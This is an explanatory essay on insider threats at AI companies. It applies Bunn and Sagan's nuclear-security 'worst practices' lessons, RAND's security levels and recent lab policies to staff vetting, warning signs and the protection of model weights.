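# Bunn and Sagan's lessons on nuclear insider threats, applied to security at AI labs

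## What Bunn and Sagan wrote, and who uses it in AI security

An insider is a person with authorised access to a facility, system or secret, whether or not they mean harm. The insider threat is the danger that such a person causes serious harm through malice, coercion, bad judgment or carelessness. It is an old problem in nuclear security, where guards and technicians are already past most of the fences and alarms. AI companies face a newer version. Training a large AI model produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Some employees work with the weights every day and, unlike an outside thief, don't have to break in to reach them.

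Matthew Bunn studies nuclear theft and terrorism at Harvard's Kennedy School. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has written on accidents and organisational failure in nuclear weapons programmes. Their 2014 paper, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* ("the Guide"), draws ten lessons from organisations that failed to stop insider threats. *Insider Threats* ("the volume"), a book they edited and Cornell University Press published in 2016, contains the longer case studies from the same project.

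### How the two works came about

The project grew out of a debate between Bunn and Sagan in the journal *Risk Analysis* over Sagan's 2004 article, which argued that extra security forces can make a nuclear site less secure. In the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *Insider Threats* podcast, a recording of a 2017 panel, Sagan recalled that the debate was largely theoretical and that it made them both realize how little good empirical work on insiders existed. To start filling the gap, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a workshop at Stanford in December 2011 with engineers, nuclear operators, military officers, officials and academics. After a second meeting, Bunn and Sagan picked the best papers for a book and wrote a summary of the lessons, which the Academy published as the Guide.

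The title *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* is a joking reference to the "best practice" guides on insiders that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Institute for Nuclear Security publish. Sagan objected that such guides rarely describe the blunders that made the practices necessary. In nuclear safety, plant staff work out the cause of an accident or near miss and pass the lesson to other operators. Nuclear security had no comparable routine when Bunn and Sagan wrote. Sagan told the panel that organisations are reluctant to discuss insider incidents even internally, and that few people at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, knew of its own past cases.

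The volume came out in 2016, though some catalogues and reviews date it 2017. Apart from the editors' introduction, it has six chapters:

- Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Dæhli examine what jihadists have written and done about nuclear insiders.
- Amy Zegart explains how the US Army and the FBI missed the danger from the Fort Hood gunman.
- Jessica Stern and Ronald Schouten cover Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.
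- Austin Long studies attacks by Afghan soldiers on the American troops training them.
- Bunn and Kathryn Glynn look at how casinos and drug manufacturers guard against theft by staff.
- Bunn and Sagan close with the worst practices guide.

Bunn and Sagan define an insider by access alone. Banerjee (2019), in *Book Review of "Insider Threats" by Matthew Bunn and Scott D. Sagan*, describes two ways they classify insiders. The first is by what the person does. A passive insider passes on information, an active one opens a door, and a violent one attacks colleagues. The second is by how the person became a danger. Some act on their own motives, some accept recruitment offers, some join the organisation as infiltrators, some act under threat, and some make mistakes. The IAEA's definition required malice, so it excluded people who act under threat or make mistakes. Bunn and Sagan thought this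 was a mistake because a site that looks only for malicious insiders will overlook careless ones.

### The claim about nuclear theft

The Guide begins by claiming that insiders either committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, somebody took bulk material without anyone noticing it was missing, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible there too. Unlike the finding about the known cases, this is a guess, but a good one, since an outsider with no help would have to get in and out of a guarded store without leaving a trace.

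Bunn and Sagan make a looser claim about sabotage, that disgruntled workers carried out "many" of the known incidents. Bunn later combined theft and sabotage in slides for a training course at Sandia National Laboratories, and the wording became "nearly all" (Bunn and Sagan 2018, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*).

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, Russia, in one of the first well-documented thefts of weapons-usable material. HEU contains enough of the isotope U-235 to be usable in a bomb, and Smirnov's was 90 percent enriched. He had worked at the plant for many years and his employers trusted him. Bunn and Sagan include the case in their lesson on background checks, with others in which people gave no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired.

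All this concerns the share of thefts that involved insiders, not the share of insiders who steal, which must be very small, since Bunn and Sagan say that only a modest number of serious nuclear cases has surfaced. The claim is therefore a good reason to investigate insiders first when material goes missing, but not a reason to think that any particular employee is likely to steal.

### The ten lessons

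The lessons below are shortened and include Bunn and Sagan's main advice on each. A red flag is behaviour that should warn colleagues or managers that someone may be a danger.

| Lesson | The mistake | The advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations | Allow for loyalties that change, among guards too |
| 2 | Thinking that background checks solve the problem | Keep defences against theft even when all staff seem trustworthy |
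| 3 | Thinking that people will read red flags properly | Find out what staff stand to gain or lose by reporting |
| 4 | Ruling out conspiracies of insiders | Design for a small group working together |
| 5 | Relying on a single protection measure | Build defence in depth, so that one failure does not give access |
| 6 | Neglecting organisational culture and disgruntled employees | Reward good security and act on complaints |
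| 7 | Forgetting that insiders may know the defences and how to get round them | Get inventive people to look for new routes, and watch the best-informed staff most closely |
| 8 | Thinking that staff follow the security rules | Fix the incentives and scrap pointless rules |
| 9 | Worrying only about deliberate malice | Make good security convenient |
| 10 | Working only on prevention | Prepare to limit the damage as well |

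### What a collection of failures can show

Most of these lessons are warnings to managers against assuming something, and stories of failure are good evidence for such warnings. For example, one proven conspiracy is enough to show that conspiracies can happen.

Bunn and Sagan's cases are much weaker evidence for anything quantitative. They chose the cases because they were failures, and they have no comparison set of organisations that had the same weaknesses but came to no harm, or that did everything right and still lost material. So nobody can tell from the cases how often a given weakness leads to disaster, or which of the ten lessons a security budget should fund first.

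Estimates of how often insiders conspire depend heavily on which crimes are sampled. In the Guide, Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which groups of insiders account for about 10 percent of cases. On the 2017 panel, Bunn cited a Sandia study of multimillion-dollar heists from heavily guarded sites, in which cases with several insiders outnumbered cases with one. Both findings may well be right, because a big heist probably needs more people.

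Most of Bunn and Sagan's cases come from outside the nuclear industry, including intelligence agencies, armies, bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug makers. They looked there partly because nuclear operators share so little, and they expect that secrecy has hidden some nuclear cases from them. This is mildly encouraging for AI labs, because lessons drawn from banks and applied to reactors may apply to data centres too. Applying them still depends on judging that the two places are alike in the ways that matter, and that judgment can be wrong. Mark Peters, a retired US Air Force officer who reviewed *Insider Threats* for Air University Press, admired the book but thought that it had too few cases and that the Afghanistan chapter applied least to a nuclear plant.

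Another gap, which Banerjee points out, is that the volume has less about organisations that see traitors everywhere. One would expect this, because the editors collected cases of missed insiders, and those involve few innocent people under suspicion. The Guide comes closest in a footnote on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Prosecutors charged Lee with stealing weapons designs for China but never proved it in court, and the judge eventually apologised for the government's treatment of Lee. Any lab that acts on lesson 3 will produce false alarms, and the cases give little help in estimating how much harm those would do.

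The advice in the table's last column is less well supported than the warnings. Bunn and Sagan say that empirical research on what works against nuclear insiders is "in its infancy", and call their paper only a beginning.

### Did terrorists want nuclear insiders?

A trusted employee with access to uranium is more dangerous if somebody is trying to recruit them. Since 2001, much of the concern about nuclear theft has been about terrorists, so it matters whether terrorist groups were in fact looking for insiders. Hegghammer and Dæhli test this in their chapter of the volume. They examined jihadist publications, online discussion (some of it on the dark web), and the record of what jihadists had done.

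They found very little. Bunn writes in his slides with Sagan that jihadists rarely mention nuclear tactics, never mention using nuclear insiders, and have not, in any known case, actively recruited one for theft or sabotage. On the panel he used the slightly softer "almost never". The lack of discussion in these sources is imperfect evidence, since a group with a serious plan would have reason to keep it out of print. Still, people who discuss tactics at length and leave this one out are probably not giving it much thought.

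In the slides, Bunn answers with a "caveat to the caveat". Insiders were involved in nearly all the known nuclear thefts and sabotage. Jihadists also use insiders outside the nuclear industry. Four insiders allegedly helped with one attack on an Afghan army base that killed more than a hundred soldiers. In Belgium, Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009, had access to a vital area of the Doel-4 reactor, and left in late 2012 to fight in Syria.

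These points show that terrorists had an opportunity to recruit nuclear staff, but they are weaker evidence that terrorists wanted to. Boughalab's case is in some ways evidence against this, since he had jihadist sympathies and reactor access, but all he is known to have done is go to Syria. An insider did sabotage Doel-4's turbine in August 2014, at a cost of about $200 million, but Boughalab had left well over a year earlier, and investigators never found the culprit. This evidence suggests that terrorist recruitment of nuclear staff was rare but reasonable to plan for.

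That should not reassure AI labs much, because the likely buyers of a stolen model are different. A rival firm or a foreign government has obvious uses for one, and people have already gone to prison for taking technology companies' secrets abroad.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public attempt to specify how well a lab should protect its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

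| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
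| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim such a system would stop most of these operations. Insiders first appear at SL3, where RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. An employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND also warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts disagreed about much, particularly the abilities of states, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

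### Who cites Bunn and Sagan

RAND does not cite the Guide, though it looks relevant here. Both the Guide and the volume would be listed under "Bunn", but the 2024 report's alphabetical reference list goes straight from Brumley to Calyptix. The most likely place to cite them would be the notes on what RAND calls human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and the like), but those notes cite FBI case pages, Justice Department announcements, official counterintelligence guidance and press reports. One of the FBI pages is about Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow. RAND came to his case independently of Bunn and Sagan, who use it as the main case in their seventh lesson.

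RAND relies mostly on government guidance for its staff recommendations. It draws on nuclear practice once, when it recommends a scheme for SL4 comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to select and continuously evaluate people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND cites the Pentagon's manual for this recommendation.

RAND's second report on the subject, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adapts the earlier framework to the methods and know-how behind AI progress, which an employee can sometimes give away in a short conversation. Insiders matter at least as much here as for weights, so the Guide's lessons would be just as relevant.

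The only evidence on citations is therefore the 2024 report, which cites neither the Guide nor the volume and draws on nuclear practice in another way. One reference list cannot show whether other writers on AI security use Bunn and Sagan, or what security teams read in private. Labs keep most of their security planning to themselves, for good reasons.

Shared sources help explain the overlap in advice. Bunn and Sagan took their database of insider crimes from a 1990 RAND study of threats to nuclear facilities, and some of their evidence on coercion from a 1980 RAND study. They used research from Carnegie Mellon University on computer sabotage, and from a Pentagon centre on personnel security on how co-workers fail to report trouble. The 2024 RAND report cites later work from both Carnegie Mellon and the Pentagon centre. Its acknowledgements include an Eric Lang, who is very likely the Eric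 L. Lang who co-wrote one of the Pentagon studies in the Guide's footnotes.

The Guide and RAND should not count as two independent sources when they recommend the same thing, because both drew on the same small group of American institutions.

The missing citation matters because Bunn and Sagan studied a different problem. RAND collected hundreds of real attacks, mainly to show that each method works and who could use it. The government manuals describe the programme an organisation should have. Bunn and Sagan asked why organisations that already had such programmes, and staff who could see that something was wrong, still failed to act.

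## Trust, screening and coercion

Bunn and Sagan's first two lessons, on "not in my organisation" thinking and on background checks, are both about how far managers trust their staff. They treat faith in background checks as a special case of the first mistake, since managers often think their staff are safe because somebody has vetted them.

Casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees will steal, so they inspect them. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite. Saying so helps morale, but managers who repeat it often enough may stop looking for problems. AI labs are probably closer to the second group, because they hire very selectively and many of their employees believe strongly in the work.

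### Indira Gandhi's guards

In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats followed, and officials posted more guards at her residence. H. D. Pillai, who ran her personal security, later said the aim was "to prevent an attack from the outside". Other officials suggested Sikh bodyguards should serve only on the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she could hardly claim to be secular if she removed one community from her house. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards killed her. One was Beant Singh, a long-standing bodyguard and her favourite, and the other was Satwant Singh, who had only recently joined the unit.

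Bunn and Sagan describe similar cases. Serving Pakistani military personnel, working with al-Qaeda, nearly killed President Pervez Musharraf at least twice. In 2011 Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, was shot by his principal guard, who had been with the family for seven years. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that a likeable employee is also trustworthy. They also say leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for personal or political reasons.

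The Gandhi case makes that last piece of advice look easier to apply than it is. Her officials wanted to move guards because of their religion, and most of those guards were presumably no danger to her. Following the advice would probably have saved her life, but nobody collects the cases in which following it would only have insulted loyal people. AI labs face a similar choice about foreign staff.

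Guards are a large part of the insider problem. In the 1990 RAND study that Bunn and Sagan drew on, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The study covered only 62 insider crimes, so guards committed about 25 of these thefts at most. Without knowing what share of the people with access were guards, we can't conclude that guards are less honest than other staff, but the figure does show that hiring more guards adds insiders who could steal. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is probably the engineer who administers access controls and logs.

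### What background checks miss

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. A better check might have caught him, but it's hard to see what a check at the time of hiring could have found about Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium at Podolsk.

Screening can also miss a threat because the employee is trustworthy but is later coerced. In 2004 thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and took their families hostage. The bank's vault needed two managers to open it together, which would stop one dishonest manager, but the thieves coerced both and left with £26 million. Police suspected the Provisional IRA. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with joining in willingly and faking his family's kidnapping, but he denied it and the court acquitted him. The two-person rule failed whichever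 account was true. The 1980 RAND study that Bunn and Sagan used found that such coercion often works in major crimes.

Austin Long's chapter in the volume concerns vetting under much worse conditions. The coalition in Afghanistan was helping to recruit and arm a large army quickly, during a war, in a country with poor records. Some of the recruits turned their weapons on the foreign troops training them, and these attacks peaked in 2012. Commanders tightened vetting and also posted armed soldiers, known as "guardian angels", to watch over colleagues working with Afghan units. The guards would help even if vetting had missed someone.

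The Afghan attacks were a harsh test of vetting. An AI lab can check degrees, past employers and references far more easily than anyone could check a village recruit in Helmand. The attacks show that vetting can fail badly when records are poor and loyalties are under pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how often it fails elsewhere.

### Do the premises hold for AI staff?

The argument behind the two lessons has three premises:

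1. Screening misses some people who are already a bad risk.
2. Some people who are a good risk when they join change later.
3. People who remain loyal can still be coerced.

Any one of the premises would be enough to conclude that protection must not depend on the loyalty of staff. None of them makes screening useless, and Bunn and Sagan recommend that organisations continue it.

Screening at AI companies probably misses some insider threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites deceptive remote-hiring schemes and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Google's hiring process did not prevent the theft, but the case doesn't settle whether he was a bad risk when he was hired. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that even world-class personnel security cannot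 remove the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

Ronald Schouten, who co-wrote the volume's chapter on the anthrax letters, later reviewed the evidence on nuclear insiders in *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019). He reports that insiders who develop a motive over time seem to be more common than those who join with one. He also describes a Pentagon study of Americans who spied. In a third of the sample, an event in the person's life during the previous six to eight months had triggered the spying. In the 1980s, 74 percent of new spies acted for money alone, but between 1990 and 2007 only 7 percent did, while 57 percent had divided loyalties. A check that looked mainly for debts would have worked much better on the earlier group.

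An AI lab has to worry about insiders motivated by money and by ideology. Model weights are valuable enough to sell, and people at the labs disagree strongly about how fast AI should advance and who should control it. RAND points out that a recruiter can use these disagreements. A foreign spy can pose as someone who shares the employee's wish for more openness or slower AI progress. The employee may not realise that a favour or a consulting fee is a bribe. Loyal people can be fooled in these ways, which is another reason not to rely on loyalty.

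There is less evidence on coercion of AI staff. RAND's examples come from other fields, such as the accusation that Russia threatened to kill Ukrainian intelligence officers' families unless the officers spied for it. But the method isn't specific to banks or spies, and an AI researcher may well have relatives in a country whose government wants the model weights.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

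The US military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is an attempt to deal with people who change. It dates from the Cold War, and has five main steps:

1. Selection: commanders identify the posts that involve nuclear weapons. Candidates for these go through a security investigation, a review of their medical and personnel records, and an interview.
2. Certification: a certifying official, often the unit's commander, decides whether the candidate is reliable enough to start nuclear duties.
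3. Continuous evaluation: supervisors, colleagues and medical staff report anything that might affect the person's reliability, such as a new prescription, heavy drinking or money trouble. People in the programme must report on themselves as well.
4. Suspension: if a doubt comes up, the official takes the person off nuclear duties while someone looks into it.
5. Removal: if the doubt remains, the official withdraws the certification. Some people regain it later.

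A suspension is not supposed to be a punishment, because an official who has to prove misconduct before acting will usually act late.

The programme has still missed dangerous people. Schouten recounts Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of its 5,000 service members had PRP certification. Within one year, Abrams found four cases in which certified people committed serious violence: a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. None was a theft or an attack on a weapon, but all were failures of a programme meant to identify people who become unstable. Like Bunn and Sagan's own cases, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

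Schouten also worries that the military might lower its standards to fill posts, because the nuclear workforce was ageing, certification rates were low, and private companies were competing for the same technical graduates. He adds that screening works only if screeners can see the relevant records, including medical ones, and know how to read them.

### RAND's version for AI labs

Under RAND's 2024 recommendations, a lab at SL3 runs background checks on all employees. Anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems also goes through extensive screening every six months.

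At SL4, RAND would put everyone with access to internal systems under a programme like the one the US government requires for handling classified information. People with direct access to the weights would come under something comparable to the PRP, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It admits that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct, but says that some kinds deter it. Investors need vetting too, because they can put pressure on a lab from above.

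SL5 adds security guards, counterintelligence support and other help for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, partly to make them harder to threaten or extort. This measure best fits the Northern Bank case, where better screening of the managers would not have helped.

A lab could copy much of the Personnel Reliability Program fairly easily, including the interviews, the repeated checks and the quick suspension of access. The medical part would be harder to copy, because military doctors can report to a certifying official, but a private employer normally has no such access to its employees' health information.

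RAND also asked experts how likely various attackers were to succeed with bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate. It scored the answers from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Attacker | Bribery | Extortion | Planted candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Professionals making opportunistic attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 4 | 4 | 1 |
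| Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Most capable states, top-priority operations | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each score describes one operation by the most capable attacker in its group against an average technology company with only SL1 security. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which may be well short of getting them. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, which varied a lot for this type of attack.

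A check before hiring mainly defends against planted candidates, and the experts thought only states were likely to manage to plant one. A wider range of attackers can use bribery and extortion, which work on people who have already passed the check. If the experts are roughly right, a lab that spends most of its vetting effort on new recruits is concentrating on the rarer problem.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. This March 2026 draft, from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the labs, divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form but limited to sources that a company can lawfully check. The two highest levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. Staff at the third level must report foreign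 contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after they leave.

Under this draft, a company would rescreen staff in its least sensitive roles every 18 months and those in its most sensitive roles every 13. RAND recommends more frequent rescreening at SL3, every six months, although the draft also includes continuous monitoring between checks. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and leave open whether any private scheme is good enough for SL5.

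### What the labs have promised

Labs publish much less about vetting than about testing their models. What they have published shows some movement on insiders.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections that Anthropic applies to models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic counted as sophisticated any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so the exclusion covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

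An admitted gap is more useful to outsiders than a promise that a lab can't keep, and Anthropic may well have had defences against such insiders that it didn't consider strong enough to promise. But the gap meant that readers of the policy could not assume "ASL-3 security" covered the problem that Bunn and Sagan describe.

Anthropic changed course in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. Including the chief executive takes lesson 1 about as far as it can go, but a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a commitment by one company to do it.

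OpenAI's public commitments are tied more closely to regulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework includes a section on security risks and keeps OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European code in 2025. Signatories agree to include insider threats in their security goals and to run background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.

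Google DeepMind mostly uses RAND's scale to define its security goals. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Since SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, a lab could meet the first recommendation and still be open to theft by its own staff.

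*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that rating holds for personnel security as well as computer security, labs already screen people with access to the weights every six months, well beyond what the European code requires.

### Should AI staff have security clearances?

A government can check things that a company can't, such as intelligence files on a candidate's contacts. *AI Security Priorities* therefore argues for clearances, or something similar, for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. Clearances would also let labs receive classified warnings about people trying to steal from them.

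The current federal clearance system doesn't suit AI labs well. According to a separate RAND report on federal vetting, an applicant needs a sponsoring government agency and official duties that require classified information. Model weights are extremely valuable but usually not classified, so many of the people who handle them have no way to get a clearance. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens.

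The US government has moved towards a middle course. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security. The memorandum listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of support. It is unclear how much help will follow.

### Objections to heavier vetting

Perhaps the most basic objection is that nobody has shown that screening predicts betrayal. Schouten says that proposed tools such as analysing employees' language are still unproven. Screening is also harder because betrayal is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers that are generous to the check, that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, and that a check catches 90 percent of thieves but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. Among 1,000 employees, it would flag about 50 honest ones, and the chance that any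 flagged person was the thief would be under 2 percent.

The best reply is that a lab can pause a flagged person's access and investigate further, as the PRP does, without treating the flag as proof of guilt. Screening can also deter people, and a combination of methods probably works better than any single test. Schouten says the insider-threat programme that President Obama ordered for federal agencies probably prevented a mass attack by Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant. That success came from monitoring people after they were hired, which fits the evidence on when people become threats.

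State law is another obstacle to screening. Many labs are headquartered in California, where an employer who commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, who told the Senate that companies can't sensibly share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. The article proposes that the government keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of jobs.

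Either change would make it easier to catch a spy, but it would also make it harder for an innocent person to contest a mistaken suspicion. The Wen Ho Lee case is a good reason to take that risk seriously. A reasonable scheme would need a way to appeal, perhaps to a reviewer who can see the secret evidence.

The objection about foreign staff rests on the largest numbers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In a more recent survey, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. A rule like the one Gandhi's officials proposed would remove a large part of the workforce, and China is trying to recruit the same people.

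In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a rule of this kind on Anthropic, requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Just Security argues for basing the depth of screening on a person's access, and for judging conduct rather than nationality. US arms-export rules offer a model. For certain transfers, companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, and nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone. Most staff would need only a light check, while the few who could move raw model weights would get the closest scrutiny. This also addresses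 much of the concern about losing recruits, provided few jobs need that access.

"A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats" does not deal fully with coercion. A researcher with parents in Beijing may have done nothing suspicious and still be easier to threaten than a colleague whose family lives in Ohio. Excluding the researcher would punish a loyal employee for somebody else's possible crime. Labs would probably do better to limit what any one person can take, and to make sure that an employee who is threatened can ask the lab for help without losing their job.

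## Warning signs, grievances and broken rules

Colleagues see far more of an employee than any screening officer does, so a lab that can't rely fully on vetting needs them to notice trouble and speak up. Bunn and Sagan's lessons on red flags (3), culture and disgruntled staff (6), broken rules (8) and harm without malice (9) help explain why colleagues often fail to do this.

### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Bunn and Sagan take their account from Amy Zegart's study of the attack. For years Hasan had told peers and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified, and had defended Osama bin Laden. He was also very bad at his job, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive.

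Hasan's superiors at Walter Reed, the army hospital where he worked, had several reasons to keep quiet. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to transfer to Fort Hood, where another command would be responsible for him. The military has a phrase, "packaged for export", for writing a good review of a bad officer so that another command will take him.

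Army record-keeping made this easier. The army kept detailed files on an officer at the local base and destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations that went with the officer contained only yes/no answers and a rating for promotion.

Those evaluations then misled investigators. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, and wanted an investigation. The task force in Washington had jurisdiction but thought the matter less urgent. An official there read Hasan's evaluations, decided that the emails were part of a research project, and didn't tell his superiors about them. Nobody interviewed Hasan or spoke to his colleagues. Neither task force was watching his later emails, though each believed that the other was.

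AI labs could easily make some of the same mistakes. Researchers often move between teams and companies, and a manager who wants a difficult researcher to leave has an incentive to praise them. One manager may know about an outburst, the personnel department about a pay dispute, and the security team about an odd download, with no one aware of all three. A lab could at least record serious security concerns in a file that follows the employee from team to team, and make one named person responsible for each open case.

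Sharif Mobley's case suggests that nuclear plants handled warning signs no better than the army did. Between 2002 and 2008 Mobley did maintenance and carried supplies at five US nuclear plants, with unescorted access to everything but the vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report such remarks, but apparently none did. In 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. He isn't known to have harmed any of the plants, so the case doesn't show that reporting his remarks would have stopped a plot.

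### How many insiders give a warning?

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of IT sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers for concerning behaviour before they attacked. RAND cites a US defence study of people convicted of exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information, in which people had noticed concerning behaviour in almost 40 percent of cases. A lab that listens to its staff may therefore still miss many insiders.

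The two studies looked at different crimes. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, started from 150 insider cybercrimes and picked out those in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or hurt a particular person. One version of the abstract gives 54 such cases and another gives 30. Most of these insiders were angry, and in 92 percent of cases the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. With so few cases, a single one changes that percentage by two or three points.

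Someone stealing model weights is more like the people in the defence study. A thief usually needs to keep the job and the access, and so has good reason to seem content, whereas a saboteur may have already lost the job and have nothing left to hide. If 40 percent is about right for weight theft, a lab whose staff reported everything they noticed would still have no warning of most thefts. If staff reported only half of what they noticed, the lab would have warning of roughly one theft in five.

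Even 40 percent may be too high. The sample includes only people who were convicted, and a thief who behaves strangely is probably more likely to get caught. Neither study shows how many honest employees behave in the same ways. Encouraging reports takes little effort and is still worth doing, but a lab also needs technical limits on copying that work when nobody suspects anything.

### Alarms that people ignore

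In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to walk through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian, on the way to and from a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays the chimney of a medical isotope facility next door released so much radiation that the American monitor kept going off, so staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every employee knew this, so an insider could have planned a theft for a Thursday.

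Something similar happened at Y-12, the complex in Tennessee where the United States stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and set off several alarms. Nobody came until they had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building and pouring blood on it. A new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, although it was before dawn. The protesters were outsiders who got this far partly by luck, whereas an insider would have known that the cameras were broken.

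In both places the staff were responding fairly reasonably to equipment that wasted their time. Telling them to take security more seriously would have done little good unless someone also fixed the cameras or moved the monitor.

Managers and guards at Y-12 had also cheated on security tests years earlier. Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the site, ran exercises in which guards tried to stop a mock attack. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be targeted, how many attackers there would be and where they would stage a diversion. Managers also swapped in their best guards and kept extra ones on standby. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded laser "hits", so that hits on them would not register. Wackenhut received an "outstanding" rating and $2.2 million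 in bonuses.

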